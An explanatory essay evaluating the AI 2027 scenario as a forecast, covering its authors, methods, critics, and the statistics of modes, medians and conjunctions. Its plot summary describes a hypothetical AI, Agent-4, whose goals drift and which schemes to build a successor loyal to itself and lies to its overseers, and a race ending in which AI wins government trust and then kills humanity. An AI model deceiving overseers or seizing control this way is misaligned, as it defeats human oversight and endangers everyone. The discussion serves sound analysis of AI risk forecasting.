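# Are detailed AI scenarios speculation or forecasting? How to judge them, and how forecasters defend them

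## What a scenario forecast is, and what critics object to

A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed story offered as a serious guess at what will happen. The best-known one about artificial intelligence (AI) is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes a fictional American company that automates its own research and loses control of the AI it builds. In one of the two endings, nearly everyone dies in 2030. The scenario went online on 3 April 2025 and, according to Rodriguez and Cox, has had millions of readers, including US Vice President J. D. Vance. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as a forecast, but some critics regard it as fiction, despite its charts.

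Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance at the AI company OpenAI until 2024, when he left because he thought it was acting recklessly. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, the American policy research group. Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, handled chips and security. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them engaging. Kokotajlo had written one earlier scenario, a 2021 blog post about the years up to 2026.

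### The story

In mid-2025, the first AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. The leading company, called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, concentrates on AIs that speed up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 helps it make algorithmic progress (better training methods, not more computing power) 50% faster than it would without AI. China pools its researchers and chips in the summer of 2026, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2, the successor to Agent-1.

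A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and cheaper. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast, because adding coding labour brings diminishing returns and other bottlenecks remain. The take-off, when AI goes from automating coding to far exceeding humans, lasts the rest of the year. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* dates its milestones as follows.

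| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of AI research, as well as the best human, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the cognitive work of AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

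By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4's training has rewarded success at tasks far more than honesty, and its goals have drifted from the ones OpenBrain wrote down. It plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of the company. The safety team finds circumstantial signs of this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

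The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the government's trust by being extremely useful and then directs a fast-growing economy of robot factories. In 2029, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart agree on a common successor, and both governments take the agreement for a peace treaty. By mid-2030, the remaining humans are in the way of the factories, and the successor kills them with biological weapons.

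In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, catches the isolated copies in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. Its replacements reason in English that people can read, and the second has the goals its makers intended. A small number of humans keep control. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, predicts that power in this case would settle on a few dozen technology executives and members of the US executive branch.

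The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then added the other to show a more hopeful course. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland also said he feared that a single ending would make readers think the team was more confident than it was. He said they had tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took more than a two- or three-month pause, but could not make the geopolitics believable.

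### How the authors made it

They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and in the technology itself.

In these exercises each player speaks for one actor, such as a government or a company, and says what that actor would do and with what effect. If others object, they argue briefly and a facilitator decides. A session takes four hours and involves 8 to 14 people. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, play begins in the story's April 2027, when a superhuman coder has been built and China has a stolen copy, because that is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The exercises are therefore relevant to the second half of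 the plot. They show what informed people think governments and companies would do once such an AI exists, but they are not evidence for when it will arrive.

That support has to come from the supplements. The AI Futures Project's *Research* page lists five:

- a compute forecast, on how many chips there will be and how much larger training runs will get
- a timelines forecast, on when the superhuman coder arrives
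- a take-off forecast, on why superintelligence might follow about a year later
- an AI goals forecast, on what such systems would want
- a security forecast, on why China could steal a model

Only part of the story was built on results worked out beforehand in the supplements. Lifland told AXRP that the compute figures came early and went more or less straight into the text, and that for the AI's goals the team listed hypotheses and picked the one they found most likely. The timelines and take-off forecasts came late. They influenced the spacing of the milestones, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, and the two documents mostly explain reasoning the team already had. The year 2027 began as Kokotajlo's own estimate, so an error in the timeline model weakens the case for that date but doesn't explain how the team chose it.

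### What the authors wanted from it

*AI 2027* aims for "predictive accuracy", though its introduction calls the task impossible. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting how superhuman AI would go in 2027 to predicting how a third world war would go that year, but with less history to draw on. They still think the attempt is worthwhile, just as it is for the US military to game out a war over Taiwan. Writing out the whole sequence forces writers to notice questions they could miss in a general statement, and concrete claims let everyone see years later who was right. Before publication, the AI Futures Project had warned that any forecast this specific "will inevitably be inaccurate". Kokotajlo and colleagues also don't recommend the events they depict, and their proposal for what should happen is a separate work from 2026, *AI 2040*.

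The comparison with war games is a good defence of a scenario's usefulness but a poor one of its accuracy. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that a Taiwan crisis deserves full defence planning even if people think it unlikely, because it is plausible and the consequences would be severe. They want governments to use AI forecasts in the same way. They also judge the forecasting methods immature, with too few forecasts that have come due and too little independent checking of the influential models. A war game succeeds if it leaves staff better prepared, whether or not the crisis happens, but a scenario meant to predict accurately must also be checked against events.

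### Four things that readers confuse

Critics and defenders of *AI 2027* disagree partly because it resembles several kinds of work, and people judge each kind by a different standard.

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a deadline, such as a 30% chance that a superhuman coder exists by the end of 2027. A single forecast of this kind is hard to refute, but with many of them an observer can check whether the events a forecaster rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time.

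An exploratory scenario has no such number. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the early Cold War, worked through how a nuclear war might unfold so that officials would think about what came after the first strike. Planners at the oil company Shell later wrote contrasting stories about the future of their business and asked how the company's plans would fare in each. Arie de Geus, who headed Shell's planning group, titled an article on the subject "Planning as Learning". Because the aim is to learn, the exercise may succeed even if none of the stories comes true.

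A quantitative model is a set of equations or a computer program that turns inputs into an output. For example, it might use the length of tasks that AIs can complete, and how fast that length is growing, to estimate when a future AI capability will arrive. Critics can examine the model's inputs and equations and run it on past data. A novelist doesn't have to provide anything that can be tested this way, and can choose events because they serve the story.

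*AI 2027* has elements of all four. It gives probabilities in its supplements and numerical estimates in a panel beside the text. The narrative resembles a Kahn or Shell scenario, but *AI 2027* presents it as a best guess, while the older planners offered a set of possibilities. Some of the dates are based on models. The narrative also contains a good deal of fiction, including a troubled President and a committee that splits 6–4.

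Some of the drama has a forecasting purpose, however. Lifland told AXRP that a writer who picks the most likely event at every step ends up with a future that is too uneventful. If a startling event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the best guess for each month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three. A realistic story must therefore contain some individually unlikely events. This is a fair reason to include surprises, but it doesn't justify the particular ones in the scenario.

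### The objections

Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, read the scenario for a *New York Times* column published the week of its release and reprinted in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He said he had nothing against forecasts in general, but this one "doesn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence" or in how AI is developing. Many readers have had the same reaction. The remark is too broad to check, because Farhadi did not say there which claims he meant, and the evidence for the chip forecast is very different from the evidence for a robot economy in 2029.

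In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes through the scenario passage by passage and calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science", though he shares its authors' worry that the world is unprepared. Marcus and Farhadi base their verdicts on several complaints, each of which can be right or wrong independently of the others.

One objection is that the scenario is improbable because it needs many developments to all happen on time. Marcus multiplies made-up odds for eight of them and gets a probability near zero. Whether that is the right calculation depends on how much the developments depend on one another and how much of the detail has to come true.

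Marcus thinks that the timelines forecast relies too heavily on a single flawed graph of the length of tasks AIs can complete, and that even on its own terms, the forecast shows only that a superhuman coder *could* arrive in 2027. All of its forecasters allowed for much later dates.

Marcus also objects that nobody explains how OpenBrain makes each Agent more capable than the last. This is overstated, because the AI Futures Project describes two techniques for Agent-3. The first lets a model pass its internal state back to its own earlier layers instead of writing its thoughts out as text, an idea that Meta researchers implemented in 2024. The second repeatedly trains a model to do quickly what it could previously do only with a lot of extra computation. The AI Futures Project can only conjecture that either technique would succeed by the spring of 2027, so Marcus can reasonably ask for more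 evidence.

The ending is harder to test. The early chapters contain figures that anyone can check, such as a 65% score for mid-2025 agents on a benchmark of basic computer tasks. Nothing comparable exists for the motives of a superintelligence in 2030, and the authors liken this part to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Accuracy in the early chapters would be some evidence of the authors' good judgement, but little evidence about whether an AI would kill everyone.

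Marcus also objects to the presentation, which he sees as a thriller made to look like science with interactive graphs and citations. The columnist in The Star, who was friendlier to the project, worried that a dramatic story passes over duller outcomes, such as AI that mostly works as intended. The presentation is a problem if readers come away more certain than the authors are. Some evidently did, since in November 2025 the authors added a note to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings" about the date. Alexander had already made the same qualification in his launch post in April.

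That note concerns the most basic complaint, that it is unclear what the scenario claims about 2027. The argument involves a few technical terms. A probability distribution gives the chance a forecaster assigns to each possible outcome, with the chances adding up to 100%. Here is an invented one for the arrival of superhuman AI.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
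| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 10% | 65% |
| 2031–2035 | 15% | 80% |
| After 2035, or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Here the running total of the probabilities passes 50% during 2029, so the median is two years later than the mode. This gap is typical of a right-skewed distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. The tail is on the late side because the event can't happen much sooner than now but could happen far later.

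Percentiles work like the median, but for shares other than half. In the table, the 10th percentile is the end of 2026 and the 80th is the end of 2035. The AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* describe the scenario's dates as "something like our mode". Alexander discussed the scenario in the post on Astral Codex Ten and suggested treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about 80% of the possibilities are slower. In order of arrival date, that is the 20th percentile, which falls about halfway through 2027 in the table. The forecaster in this example could accept both descriptions and still give odds of better than two to one that superhuman AI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

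## Working out what is claimed: the most likely year, the median, or one possible path

When *AI 2027* came out, all of its authors thought superhuman AI would more likely than not arrive later than in the story. Readers usually take a dated scenario to be its authors' median guess, with even odds of events going faster or slower. Max Harms, who mostly liked the scenario, wrote in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that nobody connected with the project seemed to expect things to go as fast as in the story, with the possible exception of the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic. A commenter under the post, evidently Jurkovic, rejected even that exception. The commenter gave a median in the second half of 2028 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all intellectual work as well as top human experts, but added that the story was close to their own most likely timeline.

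### What the forecasters believed in April 2025

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025) gives medians and 80% intervals for the arrival of the superhuman coder, the first milestone in the scenario. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the event comes before the interval starts and another 10% that it comes after the interval ends, or never. Jurkovic and FutureSearch, a forecasting group, worked on this supplement but not on the scenario. A member of the scenario team gave some of the scenario authors' own probabilities in a reply to *Comments on AI 2027*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong.

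| Forecaster | Wrote the scenario? | Median for the superhuman coder | 80% interval | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Early 2028 | – | Nearly 50% |
| Jurkovic | No | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 | Under 50% |
| Lifland | Yes | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 | At least about 20% |
| FutureSearch | No | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 | 10% or a little more |

The chances for Jurkovic and FutureSearch follow from their medians and intervals. Like Lifland, the scenario's other three authors gave it a chance of at least about 20%. Lifland has also called the scenario roughly his 80th percentile for speed, as Alexander did at the launch. That agrees with the figure in the table.

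According to the same reply, every author's most likely year for the superhuman coder was roughly 2027. Other statements are a little weaker. *Timelines Forecast* calls 2027 "one of the most likely years" in its model-based forecasts, and Lifland used almost the same words to AXRP. The difference matters because Lifland's distribution is so flat near its peak. His interval puts about 10% of the probability before some point in 2026. If he gave close to 20% by the end of 2027, 2027 itself gets about 10%. Another 30% has to fit between the start of 2028 and his median in 2030, or 10–15% a year. On these rounded figures, 2028 or 2029 is at least as good a candidate for his most likely year. 2027 was a much stronger candidate for Kokotajlo, who put nearly half of his probability in or before that year.

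### Why the date stayed at 2027

The team began the first draft in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that he kept that median until January 2025 and moved it to 2028 in February, two months before publication. The main reason he gave was an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing for the scenario's timelines supplement. They estimated how long AIs would need, after mastering a benchmark of research tasks, to acquire the skills that the benchmark doesn't test. By the time the scenario was published, its lead author therefore thought, largely because of research done for it, that it placed AGI too early.

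The team kept the date anyway, partly because they had already spent more than a year on the project and didn't want to rewrite it. Kokotajlo also had the final say, because the scenario was supposed to represent his view rather than an average of five people's. Lifland's median for AGI at the time was 2031, but he thought 2027 plausible enough to go along with it. The date was originally Kokotajlo's median, but by the time the team decided to keep it, it was their approximate mode.

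*Comments on AI 2027* called the scenario's title "very odd" and said that, by the team's own beliefs, "their warning will be falsified immediately before it is needed". One reader thought it somewhat disingenuous to choose the most likely year when the two leading forecasters had medians of 2028 and 2031, and suggested 2029 or 2030 instead. Lifland answered that the most likely year is a fair choice as long as it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about using it.

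The year 2027 passes that test for Kokotajlo, and for Lifland with a little room to spare. However, the test is very easy to pass. Lifland's distribution is so wide that a story set in the late 2030s would pass it too, so nearly everything depends on the openness. There the team did fairly well with careful readers and badly with everyone else. The launch post and the supplement gave later medians from the start. But the title names a single year, and the clarifying note on the front page came only after many people had taken 2027 as a firm prediction. (Some newspapers later compared the old mode with newer medians and reported the whole gap as a change of mind.)

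"Disingenuous" is too strong for a decision that the authors explained when they published. The complaint about communication is fair, and Lifland partly accepts it. He says he sympathises with the worry that the team will lose credibility if no superhuman coder exists by the end of 2027, and that he could reasonably have pushed for a date between his own view and Kokotajlo's. He gave some weight to telling people that things might get strange very soon, although he says the catchiness of the date was not an explicit consideration. A warning about a 20% risk can be worth publishing, but readers need to know the probability.

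### A chain of likely steps is not a likely chain

A more technical objection is that a scenario written step by step can be very unlike the future its writer expects. The team worked forwards one period at a time, and a natural way to do that is to write down what is most likely to happen next, then repeat. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, the most likely result of each toss is heads, and the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but nobody should expect to see that sequence.

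With durations, the error goes in one direction, because a stage that usually takes a year can't finish more than a year early but can finish many years late. Suppose AI has to pass through five stages in a row, and each has a lognormal duration, meaning that the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. If the median is 12 months and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8, each stage has about a two-thirds chance of taking between 5 and 27 months.

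The most likely duration of one stage is 12 × e^(−0.8²), or about 6.3 months. The mean is 12 × e^(0.8²/2), or about 16.5 months. If the stages are independent, the results in months are:

| | One stage | Five such figures added up | True figure for the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 6.3 | 32 | A little over 60 |
| Median | 12 | 60 | About 76 |
| Mean | 16.5 | 83 | 83 |

Adding the mean lengths of the stages gives the mean length of the whole sequence, but this doesn't work for medians or most likely lengths. A writer who gives every stage its most likely length ends the story after 32 months, although the most likely length of the whole sequence is about twice that and the median is 76 months. The chance that all five stages finish within 32 months is about 1%. A writer who uses the median for every stage still ends the story 16 months too early, because one very slow stage can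 add years to the total, while a very fast one can save only a few months.

The size of the error depends on whether the lengths of the stages are correlated. If all the stages ran fast or slow together, in exact proportion, the total would be five times the length of any one stage, with a mode of 32 months and a median of 60. The chance of finishing within 32 months would rise to 21%. Lifland and colleagues assume some positive correlation between the steps in their model. They reason that if one ability is hard to achieve, the others probably are too. This correlation reduces the error but does not eliminate it.

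Greater uncertainty makes the problem worse. In one step in the supplement, AI learns to do software projects from a vague description, without ready-made tests. Lifland's median for this was 6 months of progress at the 2024 pace, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 45 months. A lognormal distribution that wide has its mode at about half a month. A writer who followed the rule strictly would have AI learn this in about two weeks because the forecaster was so unsure how long it would take.

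The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's judgement about the process as a whole. This criticism would be very damaging if the team had instead added up the most likely durations. Lifland has explained that when the team speaks of a mode, it means the single most likely year for the superhuman coder. He thinks the word has no clear meaning for most other choices in the story, because the answer depends on how finely the options are divided. If a writer lists every goal an AI might have, "what its makers intended" could be the most likely single entry even when the AI is more likely to have one of the many wrong goals. The team therefore first decided whether the AI would be misaligned, and then picked one of the more probable wrong goals. Lifland told AXRP that they gave that goal perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

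This is a sensible way round the problem. A statistician would give similar advice, which is to decide how the important quantities are likely to turn out and then choose details that fit. But the team did this informally. Lifland said in the same interview that they hadn't worked out exactly what they were optimising for and probably should have included more startling events.

### The shocks that never make it into the story

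A defender of the authors compared the scenario to a work plan. Someone may expect a project to take six months but list only four months of steps, because the other two are for delays they can't name in advance. Colleagues can more easily criticise and improve the four-month plan, but the six-month estimate is better for setting a deadline.

About three weeks after the launch, Kokotajlo and colleagues used a similar argument to explain why their median was later than their mode. Suppose that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. A writer who considers them one at a time leaves all three out, because each probably won't happen. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7³, or 34%, so a story without shocks has a 66% chance of being wrong. It is still the most likely of the eight possible combinations, since a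 crash with no war and no unrest, for example, has a probability of only about 15%.

Some economic shocks would delay AI more than others. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter *Exponential View*, estimated that American tariffs could raise the cost of a leading data centre by 15–17%. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the computation used for the largest AI systems was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% loss amounts to a delay of roughly six weeks. They agreed that a full recession might matter more, though they expected the exponential growth to continue through it.

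Yitz (2025), in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, imagined everything going wrong at once. The post appeared three days after *AI 2027* and kept most of that scenario's technical assumptions but changed the politics. A trade war in 2025 leads to a depression, and OpenBrain can barely afford its next training run. The United States loses most of its supply of Taiwanese chips, and hostility to AI grows. In late 2026 China, short of computing power, invades Taiwan, where engineers at the chipmaker TSMC destroy their own factory to prevent China from taking it. The American president then limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use for itself. Replacement factories will take more than four years to build.

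AI keeps improving in Yitz's version. By early 2027 a Chinese model is somewhat better than its developer's best human researcher, but thousands of copies think too much alike to replace thousands of people, and research goes only three times as fast. By the end of the year progress is very slow.

Yitz presents this as a semi-plausible future in which superhuman AI fails to arrive by 2030, not as the most likely one. Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted that it could happen, but noted that it needs all of the shocks, not just one. With the invented 30% figures, three independent shocks would coincide only 2.7% of the time. However, Yitz's shocks are connected, since the trade war brings on the depression and the chip shortage gives China a reason to invade. Such connections make it more likely that all three shocks happen, but also that none does, which would somewhat lower the 66% chance of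 at least one.

Kokotajlo complained that Yitz's story ended too soon. Yitz had explained why AGI might not come in 2027, but Kokotajlo wanted to know what would happen in 2028 and 2029, when AGI would arrive, and how it would turn out for humanity. A chip shortage delays the events in *AI 2027* but doesn't by itself show that they won't happen. Yitz's timeline therefore illustrates well why the median should be later than the mode, but it is much weaker evidence against the rest of the forecast.

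### Questions to put to any scenario

The date in *AI 2027* comes from Kokotajlo's distribution. Five people signed the scenario and more worked on its supplements, so "the AI 2027 forecast" could mean a median anywhere from 2028 to 2033. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz, writing for FutureSearch, praised the other forecasters' work but put the superhuman coder three years later than Lifland and five years later than Jurkovic.

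The year a forecast gives depends on which milestone it refers to. When the interviewer on AXRP asked why superhuman AI arrives in 2027, Lifland first asked what kind he meant. In April 2025, Lifland forecast that AGI would arrive a year after the superhuman coder. To meet the definition of a superhuman coder, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. An AI could write nearly all of a company's code without meeting that definition.

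Readers need to know which percentile of the author's forecast a scenario represents, and whether it is the same throughout. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), a later scenario by *AI 2027* co-author Romeo Dean, has the superhuman coder arriving in 2032. Dean calls it his "mainline" scenario, but marks a place where he no longer agrees with it. He had put China's progress in lithography, the printing of circuits onto chips, at his 50th percentile. After talking to experts, he thought it would probably take longer, and he now puts the story's version at about his 30th. Readers learn more from a specific note like this than from a general warning that everything is uncertain.

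Finally, a forecast may apply only under certain conditions. The main chart in *Timelines Forecast* leaves out futures with a large catastrophe, a deliberate slowdown or a serious disruption of supply chains, which excludes Yitz's whole timeline. The separate all-things-considered forecasts do allow for geopolitics and the economy, which is one reason to quote those instead. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which revises the dates again, the AI Futures Project says its forecasts assume that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". Anyone who expects governments or companies to hold back would therefore predict later dates.

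Conditions also matter for the smaller predictions. *Comments on AI 2027* objected that OpenBrain's revenue of $140 billion in 2027 was implausible, since OpenAI expected only about $125 billion in 2029. A team member replied that the scenario was "not a median forecast but a modal forecast", and that $140 billion might even be too low if AI were as capable as the story describes. Nobody was defending the figure as a median for the real 2027. The critic answered that it was too high even with those capabilities, because big software sales to companies often take longer to close than the three to nine months by which OpenBrain leads its rivals. After they settled the condition, the two sides disagreed about how quickly businesses buy software, which is much easier to check.

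## How probable the whole story is

Marcus puts the chance that *AI 2027* comes true as written at about 4 in 100 billion. He supposes that the story depends on eight unlikely developments and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. For simplicity, he assumes that the eight are independent and multiplies their probabilities to get 0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹.

The arithmetic is right, but Marcus never says what the eight developments are. Elsewhere in the essay he mentions AI agents that stop making careless mistakes, new training techniques, specific political decisions, machines with specific motives, and humans who don't resist. Some of these are steps towards the superhuman coder. If four of the eight are, his method gives the superhuman coder a chance of 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. FutureSearch, the most sceptical forecaster in the timelines supplement, gave it at least a 10%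 chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Marcus himself says the supplement makes "a decent argument" that superhuman coding might arrive by then, which is hard to reconcile with 6 in a million.

### Steps that depend on one another

The assumption of independence matters even more than the 5%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI research turns out to be much easier than most people expect. If it does, each of the eight developments has an 80% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 1% chance. Each development still has about a 5% chance overall, as Marcus assumed. But the chance of all eight happening is about 0.05 × 0.8⁸, or 0.8%, roughly 200 million times his figure. If the eight always happened or failed together, the chance of all eight would be 5%.

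The correct calculation uses conditional probabilities. With the bar read as "given that", the rule for three steps is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Each new figure is the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. For example, a company that has a superhuman coder is much more likely to get a superhuman AI researcher soon than a company picked today. The chance of all eight steps happening depends heavily on these figures.

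| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 6% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

Most people would call a step likely whether its probability was 70% or 90%, but multiplying eight steps gives 6% if each is 70% likely and 43% if each is 90% likely. Multiplying eight rough guesses therefore gives a very rough answer.

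Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that an AI that steals money or seizes infrastructure could provoke product recalls, new laws or even an international ban. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo about Agent-4 ought to make the committee more likely to stop. For that reason, a critic could reasonably put the chance that the committee votes to continue well below 70%.

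### Steps the story could do without

Marcus says in one place that if a step fails, the whole scenario fails, and in another that the timeline merely moves back. He also says that the scenario probably underestimates the time left to prepare for general intelligence "by years if not decades". If delay is the usual result, many of his eight failures would postpone the outcome without preventing it.

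Other steps have substitutes. If the technique that lets Agent-3 think without writing out its thoughts doesn't work, a different one might. Suppose each of eight steps has a 70% chance of working by its first method, and a backup that works half the time when the first method fails. Each step's chance is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%, and the chance that all eight work rises from 6% to 27%.

Entirely different routes may also lead to the same outcome. If the story's route has a 6% chance, and the outcome has a 10% chance if that route fails, the outcome's total probability is 6% + 0.94 × 10%, or about 15%. Marcus's calculation leaves out these other routes. That is fine for estimating the probability of the story, but he draws a conclusion about what will happen to humanity.

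### The exact story and the outcome

A knockout tournament shows how far apart those two probabilities can be. Suppose 16 players enter and the higher-ranked player has a 70% chance of winning any match. In the most likely set of results, the higher-ranked player wins each of the 15 matches, but the chance of that is only 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.5%. The top-ranked player needs to win just four matches to take the title, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%. Someone who predicted every result would almost certainly get some wrong, but might still be right about the champion.

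Any detailed story about the future, including one in which AI progress stalls, has a probability near zero. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to give the outcomes it thought most likely on a few large questions, such as misalignment and the government's involvement, and knew that many of the details were individually unlikely.

One of the strangest of these details is in the race ending, where the AI keeps bioengineered human-like creatures in office-like rooms and they approve of everything it does. Marcus concludes that the chance of such creatures having replaced everyone within a decade is "indistinguishable from zero". He is surely right, but an AI could kill everyone without making any of these creatures.

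But forecasters could use the distinction between story and outcome as an excuse. If they can call every failed prediction a minor detail, nothing will count against them. They can avoid this by saying in advance which parts they are really predicting. Lifland's short list would have been more useful on the front page in April 2025 than in an interview more than a year later.

### Why added detail is persuasive

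Marcus also suspects that people find a vivid scenario more believable than they should, and good experimental evidence supports this. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, a fictional woman who was outspoken and very bright, and who had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy.

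To test whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, the psychologists reworded the first option for another group as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% of 75 students rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

Another of their experiments is closer to *AI 2027*. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together. Each forecaster saw only one version, so they can't have misread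 one by comparing it with the other.

Students made the same error when estimating the probability of a disaster. On average, they gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. Tversky and Kahneman think a plausible cause misleads people because they find it easier to judge how likely the effect would be if the cause happened than how likely both are to happen. The first probability is higher than the second, and it raises their estimate.

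*AI 2027* gives causes of this kind throughout. The theft of Agent-2 explains why the Americans feel they must hurry, and the hurry explains why they keep using Agent-4. Each added explanation makes the ending easier to believe, even though it makes the full story less probable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, applied the Istanbul result to futurists in *Burdensome Details*. He worried about "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories" that persuade people to accept many unsupported claims at once.

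These experiments don't show which estimate was wrong. The forecasters who gave 0.47% may have been too impressed by the invasion, or those who gave 0.14% may not have thought of it. A defender of scenarios can fairly say that a concrete story reminds people of a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities. They chose their problems to provoke the error, so their results don't show how common it is in ordinary forecasting.

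Asking for counts instead of percentages can make people much less likely to rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone. In one experiment, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. The second figure was higher for 65% of the students. Only 25% made this error when asked for numbers of men out of 100, and 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. A reader of *AI 2027* can do something similar by imagining 100 possible futures and counting those in which China steals a model, then those in which China steals a model and an AI also takes over.

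The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* that working through scenarios made experts raise their probabilities for the futures they imagined, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. For example, someone who imagines a fast take-off, a slow one and none at all might give them 50%, 40% and 40%. Each figure looks reasonable alone, but they total 130%. Someone who reads only *AI 2027* would have trouble noticing the mistake, because they would have inflated one figure without writing down the others.

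### The opposite error

Splitting a story into steps can also make its probability look too low, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account of three mistakes that cause it. People multiply the probabilities that the steps have today, when they should estimate each one as if the earlier steps had already happened. They forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so listing enough stages can make anything look improbable.

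Yudkowsky's example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination might fail. If Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each stage, his chance of winning the nomination was less than 2%. He won. That alone doesn't refute a low estimate, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably judged the later stages by still picturing the weak candidate his current model described, even though winning the early contests would have shown that the model was wrong.

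Experts find this kind of adjustment hard even when the surprise is real. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock compared how much experts changed their minds after unexpected events with how much probability theory required. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, made about 59% of the required change, while "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, made only 19%. Experts will probably adjust less to an event they only imagine.

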